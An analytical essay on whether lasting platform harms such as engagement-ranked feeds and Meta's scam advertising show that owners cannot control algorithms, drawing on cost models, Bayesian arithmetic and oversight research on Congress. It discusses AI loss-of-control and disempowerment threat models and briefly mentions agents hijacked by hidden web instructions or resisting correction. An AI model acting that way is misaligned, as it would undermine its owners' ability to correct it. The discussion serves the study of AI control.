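# Tolerated or uncontrollable: what persistent platform harms show about owners' control of algorithms and AI agents

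## Platform harms as evidence about control of AI

Large online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X use software to select the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Critics have tied that software to misinformation, political division and compulsive use, and some of these harms lasted for years. People who write about the risks of AI often cite this record as an early case of humans losing control of an algorithm. By the same reasoning, if companies could not control a feed, they are unlikely to control AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code, sending messages or making purchases with little supervision.

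This reasoning doesn't ask why the harm lasted. A harm can last because nobody is able to stop it, or because the company that runs the system earns money from it and leaves it alone. The two cases look much alike from outside, but they support different forecasts. An owner who tried and failed to correct a ranking system has good reason to fear a more capable one. But if the owner could have corrected it and preferred the revenue, the harm is evidence about incentives and provides little evidence about whether the system can be controlled. Here, "owner" means the people with the authority to decide what a system is for and to order it changed, and "lever" means anything they can use to change its behaviour, such as a ranking weight, a default setting or the off-switch.

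### Who thinks control is slipping

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental progress in AI, without any machine seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to serve them. Competition drives the process, since firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI make decisions.

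Recommendation algorithms play only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues list them among the few economic choices that people have already delegated. They add that these algorithms, together with A/B testing (trying two versions on different users and keeping the one that performs better), have already made content more addictive. They do not claim that platform owners have lost control of their feeds, and they expect society to drift from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions correctly. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not affect the interpretation of past platform harms.

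*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the present. It argues that loss-of-control scenarios, as it defines them, "already exist, and have existed for a long time". Its examples repeatedly involve recommenders, which it describes as filtering what voters learn, causing compulsive use and leading people into extremism. At the largest scale, it describes feeds built to maximise engagement (clicks, comments, viewing time) that skew the contest of ideas in a direction nobody chose. In these examples, individual users and then humanity as a whole lose control, but the company that runs the feed does not. A feed that holds people's attention is doing roughly what the company built it to do.

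So neither work supplies the step in the inference about the owner, though people in the industry do make claims of that kind. Jack Dorsey, a founder and former chief executive of Twitter, has said that "it's very, very hard to tell what an algorithm is going to do". De Seta and Friedman (2025), in *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, quote the remark with suspicion. They argue that technology companies profit from an air of mystery around their systems, when people make the rules. Their examples include X, where Elon Musk has repeatedly had the ranking changed to spread his own posts more widely, and Facebook, which scored reactions such as "Angry" higher than a plain "Like". Facebook began to demote posts that drew those reactions once its own research had connected the policy with misinformation and clickbait.

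The paper is an opinion piece, and its examples support a weaker claim than its title makes. Musk's changes show that X's ranking can be altered on orders, but not that every harm on X was ordered. The Facebook episode is better evidence of control, since the company both made a change and reversed it. But it fits poorly with the paper's claim that companies know very well what effects their algorithms are likely to have, because Facebook learned the effect from research after the change. A company may be able to reverse a decision without being able to foresee its results, and Dorsey's remark is only about foresight.

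### How a feed ranks posts, and where the levers are

Most of the argument depends on what an owner can adjust, so it matters how the system works. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design. A platform has too many items to examine closely on each visit, so a fast model first selects candidates. In the standard version, one neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for each item, and the model retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. A slower, more detailed model then scores the candidates. It learns a function, s(u, i, c) in the paper's notation, that estimates how useful item i will be to user u in context c, such as the time of day and the type of device. In practice, "useful" usually means likely to be clicked, bought or viewed for a long time. The system ranks the candidates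 by score and shows the top ones.

Engagement takes several forms, and a platform that predicts more than one has to decide what each is worth. A simple version of the rule is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a comment) + (w₃ × chance of a share)

A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, while post B has 20%, 0.5% and 0.2%. With weights of 1 for likes, 10 for comments and 20 for shares, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.29, so the provocative post that people argue about ranks first. If the owner lowers the comment and share weights to 1, A scores 0.13 and B about 0.21, so B ranks first even though the prediction models have not changed.

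Filters work alongside the score. A typical filter is another model that estimates the chance that a post breaks a rule, and the platform removes or demotes posts whose estimate is above a threshold. The threshold is easy to lower, but doing so catches more innocent posts as well as more harmful ones.

An owner can therefore intervene at every stage. It can narrow the pool of candidates, for instance to accounts the user follows, retrain the prediction model on a different target, change the weights, or move the thresholds. It can also make a chronological feed the default or switch recommendation off.

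Even when owners change an algorithm, the harm may continue. Models train on users' past clicks, so the effects of an old weight can persist after engineers change it. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time correction may fail for this reason, because the feedback loop continues and can restore the original disparity. They add that ranking itself concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small differences in score produce large differences in visibility even when every prediction is accurate. These problems are the best technical reason to take owners' difficulties seriously, but they fall well short of showing that owners are helpless. De Pasquale and colleagues treat the objective as something designers choose, and they propose adding fairness as a goal that the system pursues over time.

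They also report that recommenders which learn by trial and error, treating each recommendation as one step in a longer sequence, remain largely experimental in commercial use. An ordinary feed predicts and sorts, whereas an agent that plans and acts over many steps could resist correction in ways a feed cannot. Platforms might therefore be poor evidence about agents even if owners had lost control of their platforms.

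### What it means to lose control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before describing its loss. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means setting goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and then achieving them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants. Control therefore depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company can control its revenue while its users have lost control of how they spend their evenings.

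They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to get what people want from the world. Harm to users is evidence of the second, but the platform inference is about the first, owners' loss of control over the system.

The framework gives two answers to whether an owner who could stop a harm but doesn't has lost control. Under its formal definition, a party is in control of a goal if it has some system available that would reliably achieve it, so an owner with a working but unused remedy is in control. The second answer draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a system needs enough possible responses to match the disturbances it faces. Here the framework distinguishes the responses a system can make from those it will make, and control depends on those it will make. Its example is a heating system that leaves a room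 cold because its operators have capped it to save fuel, although it has the power to warm the room. By that test, an owner who holds back a remedy to save money has failed to control the harm, provided that ending the harm was its goal. If its goal was revenue, and the revenue came in, it was in control by either test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a narrower view. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control. This most naturally means that nobody is able to direct the system, so an owner who could step in tomorrow has not lost control. If it meant only that nobody happens to be directing the system, the term would cover every neglected feed on the internet and be nearly useless for forecasting. Other definitions exclude platforms for a different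 reason. One that Chin and colleagues quote from Somani and co-authors covers only failures to constrain an "autonomous, general-purpose AI", which a feed-ranking model is not.

Definitions of gradual loss of control also overlook harms that companies choose to tolerate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the risk as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, and classes it as unintentional. "Unintentional" is a poor description of a harm that a company has identified and left in place after working out what a remedy would cost.

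A plainer definition of loss of control is more useful for judging owners. An owner has lost control of a system when they want to change its behaviour but cannot. The persistence of a harm alone shows neither that the owner wants to change the system nor that they are unable to.

### Five kinds of lasting harm

People often say "we can't stop it" about several different situations that fall between a free choice and true inability. The examples in the table are schematic.

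| Case | What stands in the owner's way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated | Only its own preference; it could bear the price | Research shows that a ranking weight spreads clickbait, and the company keeps the weight because it raises viewing time |
| Too costly | A price it will not pay | A video site could end abusive uploads only by having staff watch every video before publication |
| Uncontrollable | No lever works while the system runs, at any price | Hidden instructions on web pages still hijack an AI agent after its developer has tried every known defence |
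| Dependent on rivals | Competitors who would not follow | An app would end infinite scrolling for teenagers, but expects to lose them to apps that keep it |
| Foreclosed | Its own earlier decisions | A firm dismissed the staff who could do a job by hand, and cannot now withdraw the AI system that does it badly |

Most disputes about platforms will be over whether a harm was tolerated or was too costly to fix, and the owner usually holds the figures. For the scam advertising on Meta's platforms, the answer depends on how the cost of a remedy compares with what the advertising cost and earned, a comparison that a simple model makes exact. Executives' use of the word "cannot" doesn't settle the question, because they say it about prices they dislike as readily as about technical limits. Chin and colleagues come close to blurring the same distinction when they describe an organisation that is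 stuck with an AI system. They group the "immense cost" of replacing the system with cases in which changing it is practically impossible, such as software running on a blockchain that nobody can turn off. The two may feel identical to people subject to the system, but the difference matters for a forecast because a fine, a lawsuit or a cheaper tool can change the price of replacing a system but can't supply a missing means of control.

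The blockchain example is also more extreme than the definition of uncontrollable behaviour requires. A behaviour is uncontrollable if the developer can end it only by shutting down the whole system. In the blockchain example, the developer cannot shut the system down either, which is much worse.

Kulveit and colleagues care most about the case of dependence on rivals. A single firm can always act alone, but it would lose customers by doing so. The industry as a group is held back by a lack of coordination, which no member can supply but a regulator might. It would be wrong to classify such a harm as tolerated, which implies that the firm is indifferent, or as uncontrollable, which implies that the software has escaped.

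In cases of foreclosure, whether an owner can correct a problem depends on the date, because an earlier choice can remove the ability to correct it later. Chin and colleagues describe a mild example at Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it shrank its workforce. Service then suffered, particularly on unusual requests, and the company started hiring again. Klarna could reverse its decision, at some expense. If the skilled staff had been impossible to replace, its free choice in 2024 would have left it unable to correct the problem in 2025. An analyst who looked only at 2025 would see that the company couldn't fix the problem, but miss that its own choice was the cause. Foreclosure may turn out to be the most important of the five for AI agents, because handing work to agents is the kind of decision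 that erodes an owner's ability to take the work back.

### When the staff want a change and the chief executive refuses

People within a company can disagree about whether to fix a harm. A safety team may find a harm, design a remedy and ask to apply it, and the chief executive may refuse. Does the team's inability to stop the harm mean that the company has lost control?

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which Chin and colleagues use as an example of bad decision-making, has the same structure. Engineers had identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in cold weather, and managers under pressure to keep to a schedule launched anyway. The engineers could not stop the launch, but NASA's managers could. Control is relative to who holds it, and a forecast should consider whether the people with authority had it. When a chief executive refuses a remedy that staff want,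 that is an owner's decision, so the resulting harm is tolerated if the remedy was affordable. The staff's defeat is good evidence about how the company governs itself, but it does not show that the system could not be corrected.

An executive who answers to shareholders may not have been free to order the change either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Leggett that where regulation is weak, corporations can be legally obliged to do harm if it benefits shareholders. But the shareholders could have ordered the change themselves, and it would have been just as easy to make in the software.

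Harms are harder to classify when the owner did not know about them. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a promotion with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly helped to write, and that struck the public as mockery of a 1980 massacre. According to the press reports that Chin and colleagues cite, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The company could have stopped the promotion but failed to through carelessness, which is hardly a choice to tolerate the harm and is not an inability to prevent it either.

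Assigning a harm to any of the five cases therefore requires first establishing who knew about it, who asked for a fix and who had the authority to approve one. When a safety team writes that it "cannot" fix a problem, it may mean that the technology doesn't allow a fix or that the company decided against one.

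## Theory: why a lasting harm does not prove inability

A harm that lasts from one year to the next is much weaker evidence that the company could not stop it than outsiders often assume. They can see that the harm continued, but they seldom see what the safety team wrote or what the chief executive answered. A simple model of the owner's decision explains why the evidence is weaker than it seems and identifies the cases in which a lasting harm is strong evidence of inability.

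### When an owner stops a harm

The model compares two sums of money over the same period, such as a year. The cost of control, c, is the least the owner would have to pay to stop the behaviour. It includes engineers, reviewers and legitimate activity lost by mistake, such as honest advertisements that a stricter filter blocks. The owner's net loss, L, is what the behaviour costs the owner minus what the owner earns from it. Refunds, fines and departing users raise L, while fees and advertising revenue lower it. L is negative when the behaviour earns the owner more than it costs them.

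Leaving the behaviour alone costs the owner L over the year, while stopping it costs c. If only money counts, stopping is the better choice exactly when c is less than L.

So an observer learns that c was below L when an owner ends a harm, but only that c is at least L when the harm lasts. If L is $1 million, the remedy could cost $1 million or slightly more, or there could be no remedy at all. If L is zero or negative, the observer learns nothing about c, because a remedy can't cost less than nothing and the harm would have lasted whatever the remedy cost.

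A hypothetical classified advertising site earns $50 million a year in fees from scam advertisements and loses $20 million a year to refunds and lost customers, so L, its net loss from the scams, is minus $30 million. A filter that would stop the scams costs $25 million a year, made up of $10 million to run it and $15 million in honest business turned away. The owner leaves the scams up, and would do so even if the filter were free. Then a regulator starts to fine the site $70 million a year. The scams now cost the site $90 million, L rises to $40 million, and the owner switches the filter on, although the software, the engineers and the scammers have not changed. Had the fine been $50 million, L would have reached only $20 million, less than the cost of the filter, and the owner would have left the scams up. The public would then have seen a company paying heavy fines while the scams went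 on, which would look even more like an inability to stop them.

This comparison leaves out harm to anyone but the owner. If the scams take $500 million a year from their victims, that sum affects the owner only to the extent that it comes back as refunds, fines or lost business. Because the owner's decision depends on its own losses, a harm can be very serious for victims without giving the owner enough reason to stop it. People often overlook this when they assume that a company would have stopped such a serious harm if it could.

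For uncontrollable behaviour, c is in effect infinite, because no payment ends the behaviour while the system keeps running. The harm then lasts however large L becomes, unless the owner shuts the whole system down, which an owner will do once L exceeds everything the system is worth. The end of a harm therefore shows that c was below L only if the owner stopped the behaviour and kept the system. Harms also end by themselves, for instance when scammers find an easier target, and such an ending is no evidence about whether the owner could have stopped the harm.

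The model treats the owner as a single well-informed person, which no company is. Owners act on their own estimates of c and L, so a company that has never estimated the cost of a remedy, or hasn't noticed that its users are leaving, can let a harm continue even when stopping it would cost less. The person who decides may also have different incentives from the company, as when a manager's bonus depends on viewing time. Such mistakes and private interests mostly give a controllable harm more ways to last, so they further weaken the inference from persistence to inability.

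### How far persistence should move an estimate

We can quantify this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The strength of evidence depends on how much more often it appears under one explanation than under the other. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 controllable harms, meaning that some finite price would stop them, and 100 uncontrollable ones. All the uncontrollable harms last, but how many of the controllable ones last depends on what they cost the owner.

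| Effect of the harm on the owner | Controllable harms that last, of 100 | Uncontrollable harms that last, of 100 | Chance that a lasting harm is uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns money | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Costs a little | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Costs a great deal | 5 | 100 | 95% |

No owner stops a harm that pays, so all 200 last, and an observer who began at even odds stays there. With a mildly costly harm, 190 last and 100 of those are uncontrollable, which is about 53%. With a very costly one, 105 last and 100 are uncontrollable, or about 95%. In general, if p is the chance of uncontrollability before the evidence comes in and q is the share of controllable harms that last anyway, the revised chance is

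p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q).

The value of q in this formula depends on how c compares with L. Suppose the cost of stopping a controllable harm is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and $100 million. If the harm loses its owner $10 million, stopping it costs at least that much in 90% of cases, and in those cases the harm lasts. If it loses the owner $95 million, it lasts in only 5% of cases. The 95% result therefore depends on an assumption about how expensive remedies can get. If a fifth of controllable harms were too expensive to stop even at a $95 million loss, the chance that a lasting harm is uncontrollable would be 83%.

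The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts out thinking that one harm in ten is uncontrollable ends up putting the chance of uncontrollability at 10% for the profitable harm, 11% for the mildly costly one and 69% for the very costly one. Even strong evidence therefore leaves a sceptic with some doubt. The profitable harm leaves every observer's estimate unchanged, whatever they believed at first.

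How long a harm lasts is weaker evidence of uncontrollability than people expect. Suppose a harm that costs its owner a little lasts for ten years, and each year brings a fresh 10% chance of finding a remedy worth buying. A controllable harm would last all ten years about 35% of the time, and the chance that the harm is uncontrollable rises from 53% after the first year to 74% after the tenth. But if the price of a remedy and the owner's loss from the harm stay the same, the owner makes the same decision every year, and the later years add no evidence. If the harm is profitable for the owner, even ten years of it leave the odds of uncontrollability unchanged.

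### The same puzzle in the study of Congress

Political scientists faced this problem long before social media feeds became a concern. The US Congress creates regulatory agencies, gives them wide powers and then seems to ignore them. It rarely holds hearings and gives appointments and budgets only cursory attention, and its members often know little about what the agencies do. Many scholars took this as evidence that the agencies had escaped control.

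Weingast and Moran pointed out in their 1982 essay *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the facts taken as evidence of an uncontrolled agency also fit the view that Congress is in control. Congress can steer an agency quietly through subcommittees, which can reward it with money and influence who gets appointed, and through informal monitoring by staff. It keeps hearings and investigations in reserve as punishment, the "club behind the door". Officials who know what would provoke that punishment take care to avoid it. The better the threat works, the less often Congress has to carry it out, so a lack of hearings doesn't show whether an agency is obedient or independent.

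Scholars call this observational equivalence, meaning that two explanations predict the same observations, so no quantity of those observations can separate them. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2009), in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, credit the point to Kiewiet and McCubbins, who noted in 1991 that an agent that is never punished because it always complies looks identical to an agent that nobody can punish. The profitable harm in the Bayesian example is another case. A platform owner who never changes the ranking may be unable to change it or may like the results.

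Weingast and Moran needed another kind of evidence, so they looked for a time when the overseers' wishes had changed and checked whether the agency followed. They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator. In the 1970s the FTC sued the largest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it was known as the typical runaway agency, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial work.

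Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted for most of that time. Three senators on the subcommittee that supervised it had held hearings on subjects that later became FTC cases, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the agency for moving too slowly. The FTC's chairman from 1977 had written much of the new consumer legislation as a Senate staff member. But only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had sat on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores legislators' votes, fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate average fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the clash of 1979 happened because new overseers reversed their predecessors' policy.

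They also compared the subcommittee's ratings with the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the members were more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer-credit law. The fuller version of the study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), set out a formal model and reported substantial evidence that Congress systematically influenced the agency's decisions.

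The political scientist Terry Moe objected in 1987 that these theorists had assumed control and then illustrated how it might work, which shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. This account of his objections comes from Wikisum's *Moe*, an unsigned student summary whose host does not vouch for its accuracy. He also disputed the mechanisms of control. He argued that cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly weakens enforcement further, that threats of new legislation have little force because legislation is hard to pass, and that the president makes the appointments. On the FTC, he credited President Nixon, who had appointed two successive chairmen to clear out patronage staff and turn it into an activist agency, while Congress mostly went along.

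Moe also argued that the statistics were wrong. He seems to have been at least partly right, since Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a summary from the same student archive, reports serious problems with the original analysis and says that the two authors redid it with a colleague in 1986. The case for congressional control of the FTC is therefore weaker than the 1983 article made it. The logical point that rare hearings cannot settle the question still holds, because Moe's own argument relies on distinguishing what is possible from what has been shown.

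His complaint applies just as well to careless use of the cost-and-loss model. The model shows that a profitable harm would last even if the owner could stop it, but not that the owner could stop it. Persistence alone makes neither claim more likely, so a critic who says that a platform "could have fixed this any time it liked" needs other evidence, just as the platform does when it says it was helpless.

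In *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, Whittington and Carpenter argue that there is a third possibility besides control and escape, which they call acquiescence. Congress sometimes gives way to an executive with power of its own, without willingly handing over its authority or getting what it wanted. As examples, they cite the rise of the executive budget system in the 1910s and 1920s and the replacement of party patronage by merit hiring, where Congress did not substantially get its way. They add that a legislature lacks the authority to instruct the president, which a principal would normally have.

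The comparison with platforms becomes weaker here, because a ranking model has no constitution or voters behind it, and an engineer can change its weights without negotiating with it. Acquiescence describes platforms better when the resistance comes from other people, such as rivals who would take the users or advertisers who would leave.

Carpenter's historical work raises a more awkward problem for inferring control from how an agent responds when its overseers' wishes change. As Caughey and colleagues summarise it, capable agencies can build coalitions of supporters and change what politicians want. An agency and its overseers may therefore agree because the agency has persuaded them, which looks like perfect obedience but is the deepest kind of autonomy. A feed does not lobby, but a company can come to depend so heavily on a feed's revenue that it no longer wants to change the feed. AI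 agents that draft forecasts and advise managers could affect an owner's estimate of L much more directly, and the owner's contentment would then be poor evidence of control.

### Waiting for an alarm

An overseer who does little may be waiting for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two styles of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. On patrol, Congress inspects agencies on its own initiative to look for trouble. With fire alarms, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, it prefers to let third parties watch the agencies under established rules. A business or pressure group that dislikes an agency's decision has a strong reason to complain, which saves Congress the expense of inspecting the agencies itself.

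Platforms also rely heavily on alarms, in the form of user reports, complaints from advertisers and newspaper investigations. This is a cheap way to run a very large system, but it leaves harms in place when the victims don't know they are victims or when their complaints cost the company nothing. A controllable harm can then last for years because L stays low or because nobody with authority hears about it. A large share of these quiet harms would therefore last even if the company could control them, so their persistence is weak evidence that it can't.

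According to the student summary, Moe objected that alarms don't correct every agency that strays. Members of Congress respond when doing so wins votes, so they correct the agencies that draw political attention and let the others drift within unspecified limits. Alarm-based oversight therefore gives an owner the ability to correct a harm without ensuring that the correction happens. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, is more optimistic about the oversight Congress does undertake, and argues that it significantly affects what agencies do and that scholars too often overlook it.

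The disagreement has as much to do with assumptions as with evidence. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one group of scholars who assume that expert officials will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and who conclude that delegating power amounts to giving it away. Another group sees a lot of oversight and assumes that it is enough. In arguments about platforms, one side likewise assumes that the engineers understand the system, and the other assumes that nobody does. Both sides would have predicted a lasting harm, so each takes it as confirmation of its own view.

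### Control held in reserve

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term "virtual control" for the position of someone who doesn't need to intervene in a process because it is going as they wish, but who would intervene if it weren't. A rider who lets a horse choose its own way home on a loose rein has virtual control of the journey if the rider would pull the rein at a wrong turn and the horse would respond. Somebody watching from the roadside cannot tell whether the rider is paying attention, cares where the horse goes, or holds a rein that still works.

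Virtual control explains the "club behind the door", but it requires the willingness to intervene as well as the ability. An owner who would intervene the moment advertising revenue fell has virtual control over revenue. If the same owner could stop a harm to users but never would, the owner has no virtual control over that harm. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish the responses a system can make from those it will make. Forecasts about whether machines will escape their owners depend on the owners' ability, but users and regulators have good reason to care about willingness too.

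A company can easily claim that a control it has never used would work if needed, and it risks nothing by saying so until someone tests it. Meanwhile, the staff who understood the control may leave, and other software may come to depend on the setting it changes. The company can check by occasionally using the control when nothing is wrong, since a successful test last month is much better evidence than a ten-year-old entry in the manual.

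### Is a system's purpose what it does?

The opposite of inferring inability from persistence is to treat every lasting harm as something the owner chose. This view is often summed up in a slogan from Stafford Beer, a management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *Systems*, Dash (2024) defends a strong version, that "the machine is never broken", and recommends starting from the assumption that a system was designed to produce exactly the results it does. On that assumption, a platform that spreads misinformation for years was built to do so.

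Scott Alexander criticized the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by applying it to ordinary cases. By its logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, the Ukrainian army exists to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and New York's buses run to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure. The army is trying to win against an opponent that is trying to do the same. The buses run to carry passengers, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect.

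The cost-and-loss model separates these examples more sharply than the word "purpose" does. The hospital loses a great deal by every failure, but it has no way to cure everyone, so its failures last because c is out of reach. A platform fighting organised scammers is sometimes in the army's position, since the scammers change their methods whenever a filter starts to work. The bus operator, by contrast, could end the emissions tomorrow by stopping the buses, or more slowly by replacing them, at a price. Alexander is right that the emissions are nobody's purpose, but an owner may be able to stop a side effect and still decide to live with it. Calling a harm unintended therefore doesn't show whether the owner could stop it.

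Many people defended the slogan, and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (POSIWID is the slogan's abbreviation). The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed, but objected that the slogan presents this as the only explanation. He thinks that systems fail for many reasons, usually several at once, and that nobody can know which without looking closely. That fits the arithmetic for profitable harms, where persistence is consistent with both explanations.

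A commenter called Rob made a better case for Beer. Clients had spent years telling Beer about the good intentions behind their systems, and Rob argued that carrying on once a system's results are known amounts to accepting them. He compared this to a man who keeps adopting shelter cats to replace the ones coyotes eat, and who is in effect feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Alexander doubted that people defend systems in this way. The comparison works because the man could easily keep the cats indoors. Without such a remedy, carrying on shows only that the owner prefers the system with its harm to no system at all. A hospital that goes on treating patients while some of them die has accepted the deaths only in that sense.

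Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, improved on the slogan by asking whether a system would gladly drop its harmful effects if it could keep the useful ones. In the terms of the model, this test offers the owner a free remedy and sees whether the owner takes it. An owner who refuses must be gaining something from the harm, so L is zero or negative. An owner who accepts was held back by the remedy's cost, or by having no remedy. The test therefore shows whether the owner wants the harm gone, but a separate test, such as a large fine, is needed to show whether the owner can remove it. Alexander liked the suggestion but asked who the "system" is when a charity's board would accept a change and its chief executive would not. For a company, it is the owner, although outsiders may have trouble identifying the owner.

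He also asked what a claim about purpose would predict. The belief that a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible predicts that it will eventually adopt a cheap new treatment. The belief that it wants to cure exactly two-thirds predicts that it would sabotage itself if the cure rate rose to 70%, which no hospital would do. Similarly, Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out, but assuming that it is trying correctly predicts that it will question security staff and intercept messages. Failed attempts leave traces like these, which are the best available clue to whether a company is unable or unwilling to end a harm. A company that badly wants to end a harm and can't will have spent money, tried remedies and abandoned some of them, while one that never wanted to will have little of this to show.

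### The harms nobody remembers

Even an observer who avoids all these mistakes in judging a single case can misjudge the whole record, because the record is not a fair sample. When a harm costs the owner a lot and is cheap to stop, the owner stops it quickly. A wave of spam that engineers block in an afternoon leads to no book or parliamentary inquiry, and hardly anyone outside the company remembers it a month later. People mostly remember and study the harms that lasted, which are those for which c was at least as large as L.

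Suppose platforms produce 1,000 new harms, of which 100 are uncontrollable. Of the 900 that owners could stop, 600 cost the owner more than the remedy would, and these disappear within weeks. The other 300 earn money and stay. A few years later, 400 harms remain, and 100 of them, or 25%, are uncontrollable, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. The 25% figure is the right estimate for a harm picked from those that lasted, but it is two and a half times too high for the next harm to appear.

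Selection also removes some uncontrollable harms from the record. If such a harm costs the owner more than the system is worth, the owner withdraws the system and the harm ends. Suppose this happens to 40 of the 100 uncontrollable harms. The list then holds 360 harms, of which 60, about 17%, are uncontrollable. The withdrawn systems were the clearest cases of owners who wanted control and lacked it, but the record covers only systems still running. It therefore underrepresents both harms that were easily fixed and harms that led to withdrawal, and most of the harms left in it are ones that were profitable for owners.

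Research on agencies has a similar gap. Caughey and colleagues complain that studies of whether an agency changes course after a political upheaval cover only public controversies and miss influence exercised behind the scenes. Weingast and Moran partly guarded against this problem by choosing the agency with the worst reputation for escaping political control, where evidence of control was least likely to turn up, though they conceded that one agency does not settle the matter. A comparable study of platforms would start with a company's complete log of incidents, including those it resolved within hours, and count how many it could not resolve. Companies keep such logs but seldom publish them.

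## Internal documents and public statements

A company's internal documents can sometimes show whether it chose to allow a harm or could not stop it, which the harm's persistence alone cannot show. In these documents, staff record how large a problem is, what a remedy would cost and what their superiors decided. Outsiders rarely see them unless an employee leaks them or a court orders the company to produce them. Public statements are much easier to find, but companies write them to persuade.

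### How to grade a document

Historians ask who wrote a document, what the writer was in a position to know, and who was meant to read it. An engineer's note to colleagues on the night of a failure is usually better evidence about the failure than the press release a week later. Political scientists also ask how well a piece of evidence separates rival explanations. The best-known version of this method, in Stephen Van Evera's 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, grades evidence by how firmly one explanation predicts it and whether the rivals predict it too.

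An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, a sound alibi clears a man suspected of a murder in Boston, but his presence in the city that day doesn't convict him. Passing a smoking-gun test is close to proof, but failing it means little. A witness who saw the suspect holding the smoking gun nearly settles the case, but most murders have no such witness.

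The Bayesian arithmetic used for persistence also applies here. The percentages below are invented, and the observer starts by assuming it is equally likely that owners choose to tolerate the harms or are unable to stop them.

| Document | Chance it exists if the owner chose the harm | Chance it exists if the owner was unable to stop it | Chance of choice if it turns up | Chance of choice if it does not exist |
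|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: executives received a report of the harm | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: an executive refused a working remedy to protect revenue | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The last column assumes that somebody has searched the whole archive. When the evidence is a leak, a missing document means much less.

The explanation that the owner chose the harm can be true only if somebody with authority knew about the harm and the company had at least one measure that would have reduced it. A record of a working measure, its cost, and the company's refusal to use it because of that cost would be very strong evidence for this explanation.

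An owner who sincerely tried and failed to stop a harm should have left a record of abandoned remedies. The absence of such a record would count strongly against a claim of inability, though its presence would not prove the claim. A report from engineers who had been told to end the harm whatever the cost to the business, and who had failed with every measure they tried, would be strong evidence of inability.

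Internal documents rarely show that a platform was unable to fix a harm, but some give partial evidence of it. In 2019 a senior engineer at Facebook estimated that its automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only about 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought that, without a major change of strategy, it would be very difficult to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term. The Wall Street Journal published the estimate in October 2021. He didn't have an unlimited budget, so the estimate doesn't prove that Facebook was unable to do better. It is still good evidence of a technical limit, because he was telling colleagues something the company would have preferred not to hear.

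### Meta's scam advertising

In November and December 2025 Reuters published a series investigating advertising at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The reporters had seen documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote over about four years. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it.

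In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. They also estimated that users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which show clear signs of fraud, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from this narrower group, roughly 4% of its revenue.

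Staff also expected the scams to bring the company fines of up to $1 billion. In a document from November 2024, they noted that the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

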